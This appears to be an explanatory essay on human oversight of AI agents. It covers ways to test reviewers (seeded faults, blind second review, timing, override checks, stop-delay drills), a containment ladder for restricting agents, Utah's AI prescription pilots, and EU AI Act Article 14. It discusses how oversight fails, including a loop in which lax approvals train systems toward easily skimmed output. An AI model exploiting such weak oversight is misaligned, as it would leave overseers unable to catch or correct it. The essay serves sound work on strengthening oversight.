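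One mistaken $80 credit doesn't justify requiring approval for every credit again. Checking all 300 daily credits for a five-day week would take 50 hours and cost $3,000 at $1 a minute. That is worthwhile if the error rate has risen to 3%, because the errors would cost $3,600 in the same week. For a $1,500 card refund, one unexplained error is a good enough reason to tighten review.

The shop can also restrict an agent without shutting it down completely. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" developed at IBM, which first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and finally shuts it down permanently.

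The person who decides to loosen human oversight shouldn't be the one who gains most from the change. In Utah, a company can propose benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the relevant regulator must approve them. The office must also approve each move to a later stage and can end a pilot at any time. The doctors' licensing board was left out at first. In April 2026 it called for Doctronic's immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted it, but the state refused, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Nolla met the board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

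In the refund shop, any clerk should be able to tighten the rules immediately, but loosening them should require approval from both the manager responsible for losses and someone outside the refund team.

### Five ways to test reviewers

**Seeded faults.** The shop slips an invented claim with a known fault into the clerk's queue and sees whether she stops it. The harness must block the payment even if she approves the claim. If she catches 16 of 20, her measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

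Seeded faults can make a reviewer look better than she is, because they may be more obvious than real ones or she may learn to recognise them. Frequent tests also make her more alert, because she meets more faults than usual. The shop can reduce these problems by copying real past mistakes and inserting them rarely, but it can't seed a fault that nobody has thought of.

In a blind second review, a second clerk judges the same cases without seeing the first clerk's decisions or the agent's recommendation. Suppose the first clerk finds 30 bad refunds, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first clerk caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If that rate holds for all bad refunds, there are about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. The clerks found 36 different ones between them, so there are about four that neither found.

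The calculation assumes that the two clerks miss different things. If they share a misleading summary, the estimate will be too low.

**Time per decision** can reveal skipped checks. If opening and reading the tracking record takes two minutes, a clerk who typically decides in five seconds isn't doing it. Mitchell and colleagues also look for decisions that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for difficult cases that take no longer than easy ones. But people also get faster with practice, and a clerk who had a request open for ten minutes may have been away from the desk.

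**Overrides.** An override is a decision to reject or change what the agent proposed. In this invented example, clerks in two shops each refuse 1% of requests:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad requests | 10 | 100 |
| Requests refused | 10 | 10 |
| Bad requests among those refused | 9 | 1 |
| Bad requests approved | 1 | 99 |

A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the agent is excellent or that the clerk isn't reading. To tell which, someone has to recheck the refusals and a random sample of the approvals. In a sample of 50 approvals, shop B would find about five bad ones. If it rechecked only the refusals, it would learn that the clerk refuses some good requests but not that she approves almost every bad one.

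**Delay until a stop takes effect.** The shop runs the agent on test accounts, presses stop, and looks for actions that still arrive in the payment and email systems. The delay ends with the last action, even if the screen showed "stopped" earlier. An announced drill can hide most of the real delay, because the right person is already at her desk and expecting it. An unannounced drill on a Sunday night, timed from the first wrong action, is much more realistic.

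All this measurement has risks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Numbers also become less reliable once they are targets. If the clerk's bonus depends on taking longer over each decision, she can wait before she clicks. The shop should use the results mainly to change her workload and what she sees on screen.

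### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Bengio and colleagues quote the main powers an overseer must have, which are to interrupt the system with a "stop" button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 14 also covers interpreting outputs, watching for anomalies and staying alert to automation bias.

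The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Most refund agents aren't high-risk, so neither date applies to them.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, and the power to reverse an output implies that some corrections can come later. After-the-fact review could therefore be part of a lawful arrangement, but a weekly review alone would probably not be enough, because nobody could interrupt the system between reviews. If an employer uses an agent to reject job applicants, daily review might be enough if a trained person can stop the agent at any time and reopen a rejected application before the job is filled. If rejections can't be reversed, a person has to check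 them before they take effect. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Regulators may later interpret the Article differently. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026, and that the technical standards on human oversight were still drafts. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An employer that can't tell which model version rejected an applicant could therefore have a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

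Researchers who study oversight usually treat after-the-fact review as a supplement to other methods. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who study results over days or weeks and redesign the system, and people who enforce the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach suits agents at all, since companies build them to work largely without people.

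### When required oversight does harm

A legal requirement for human oversight can also make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement can then legitimise a flawed system, because officials can point to the human check instead of fixing the system or asking whether to use it at all. It can shift blame for failures from the agency and vendor to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

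Utah's pilots show why this is a reasonable worry. The state refused to suspend Doctronic on the grounds that a physician reviewed every refill decision. That was true in the first stage, but the argument no longer applies once physicians review decisions only afterwards. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. In the final stage, a harmful prescription could carry a clinician's name without any clinician having read it.

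The state has also tried to keep the companies responsible. They must have insurance or cover their own liability, and they can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But Mello found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injure patients, according to TechTarget.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires, and they also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on people's approvals, so a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent may teach a system to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. A staged pilot has a similar weakness, because physicians who approve Nolla's prescriptions too readily let mistakes through and also raise the agreement rate that qualifies the system for less oversight.

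One objection to the concern about skill loss is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise as part of a longer plan. This difference is real but doesn't show how much skill people will lose. A long-term study of people who supervise agents would be better evidence.

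Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong and can encourage too much trust. They also propose changes to the job. For example, the clerk could record her own decision before she sees the agent's, which prevents anchoring but takes almost as long as handling the claim alone. Her pay shouldn't depend on how many refunds she approves. The breast-screening trial is a good reason to keep review, since experienced radiologists with AI support found more cancers with far fewer readings.

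Limits on what a system may do are often a stronger safeguard than human review, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. Utah has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far, and Nolla's system can't prescribe pills. The state's AI office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Green proposes making agencies justify a system before they adopt it. They would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and the public would then review that justification. Seeded faults and blind reviews could provide evidence about the overseers, but they can't settle whether the algorithm is appropriate. For example, several members of Utah's medical board objected that Doctronic renewed prescriptions without anyone seeing the patient, which would still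 be true if a reviewer caught every error in the paperwork.
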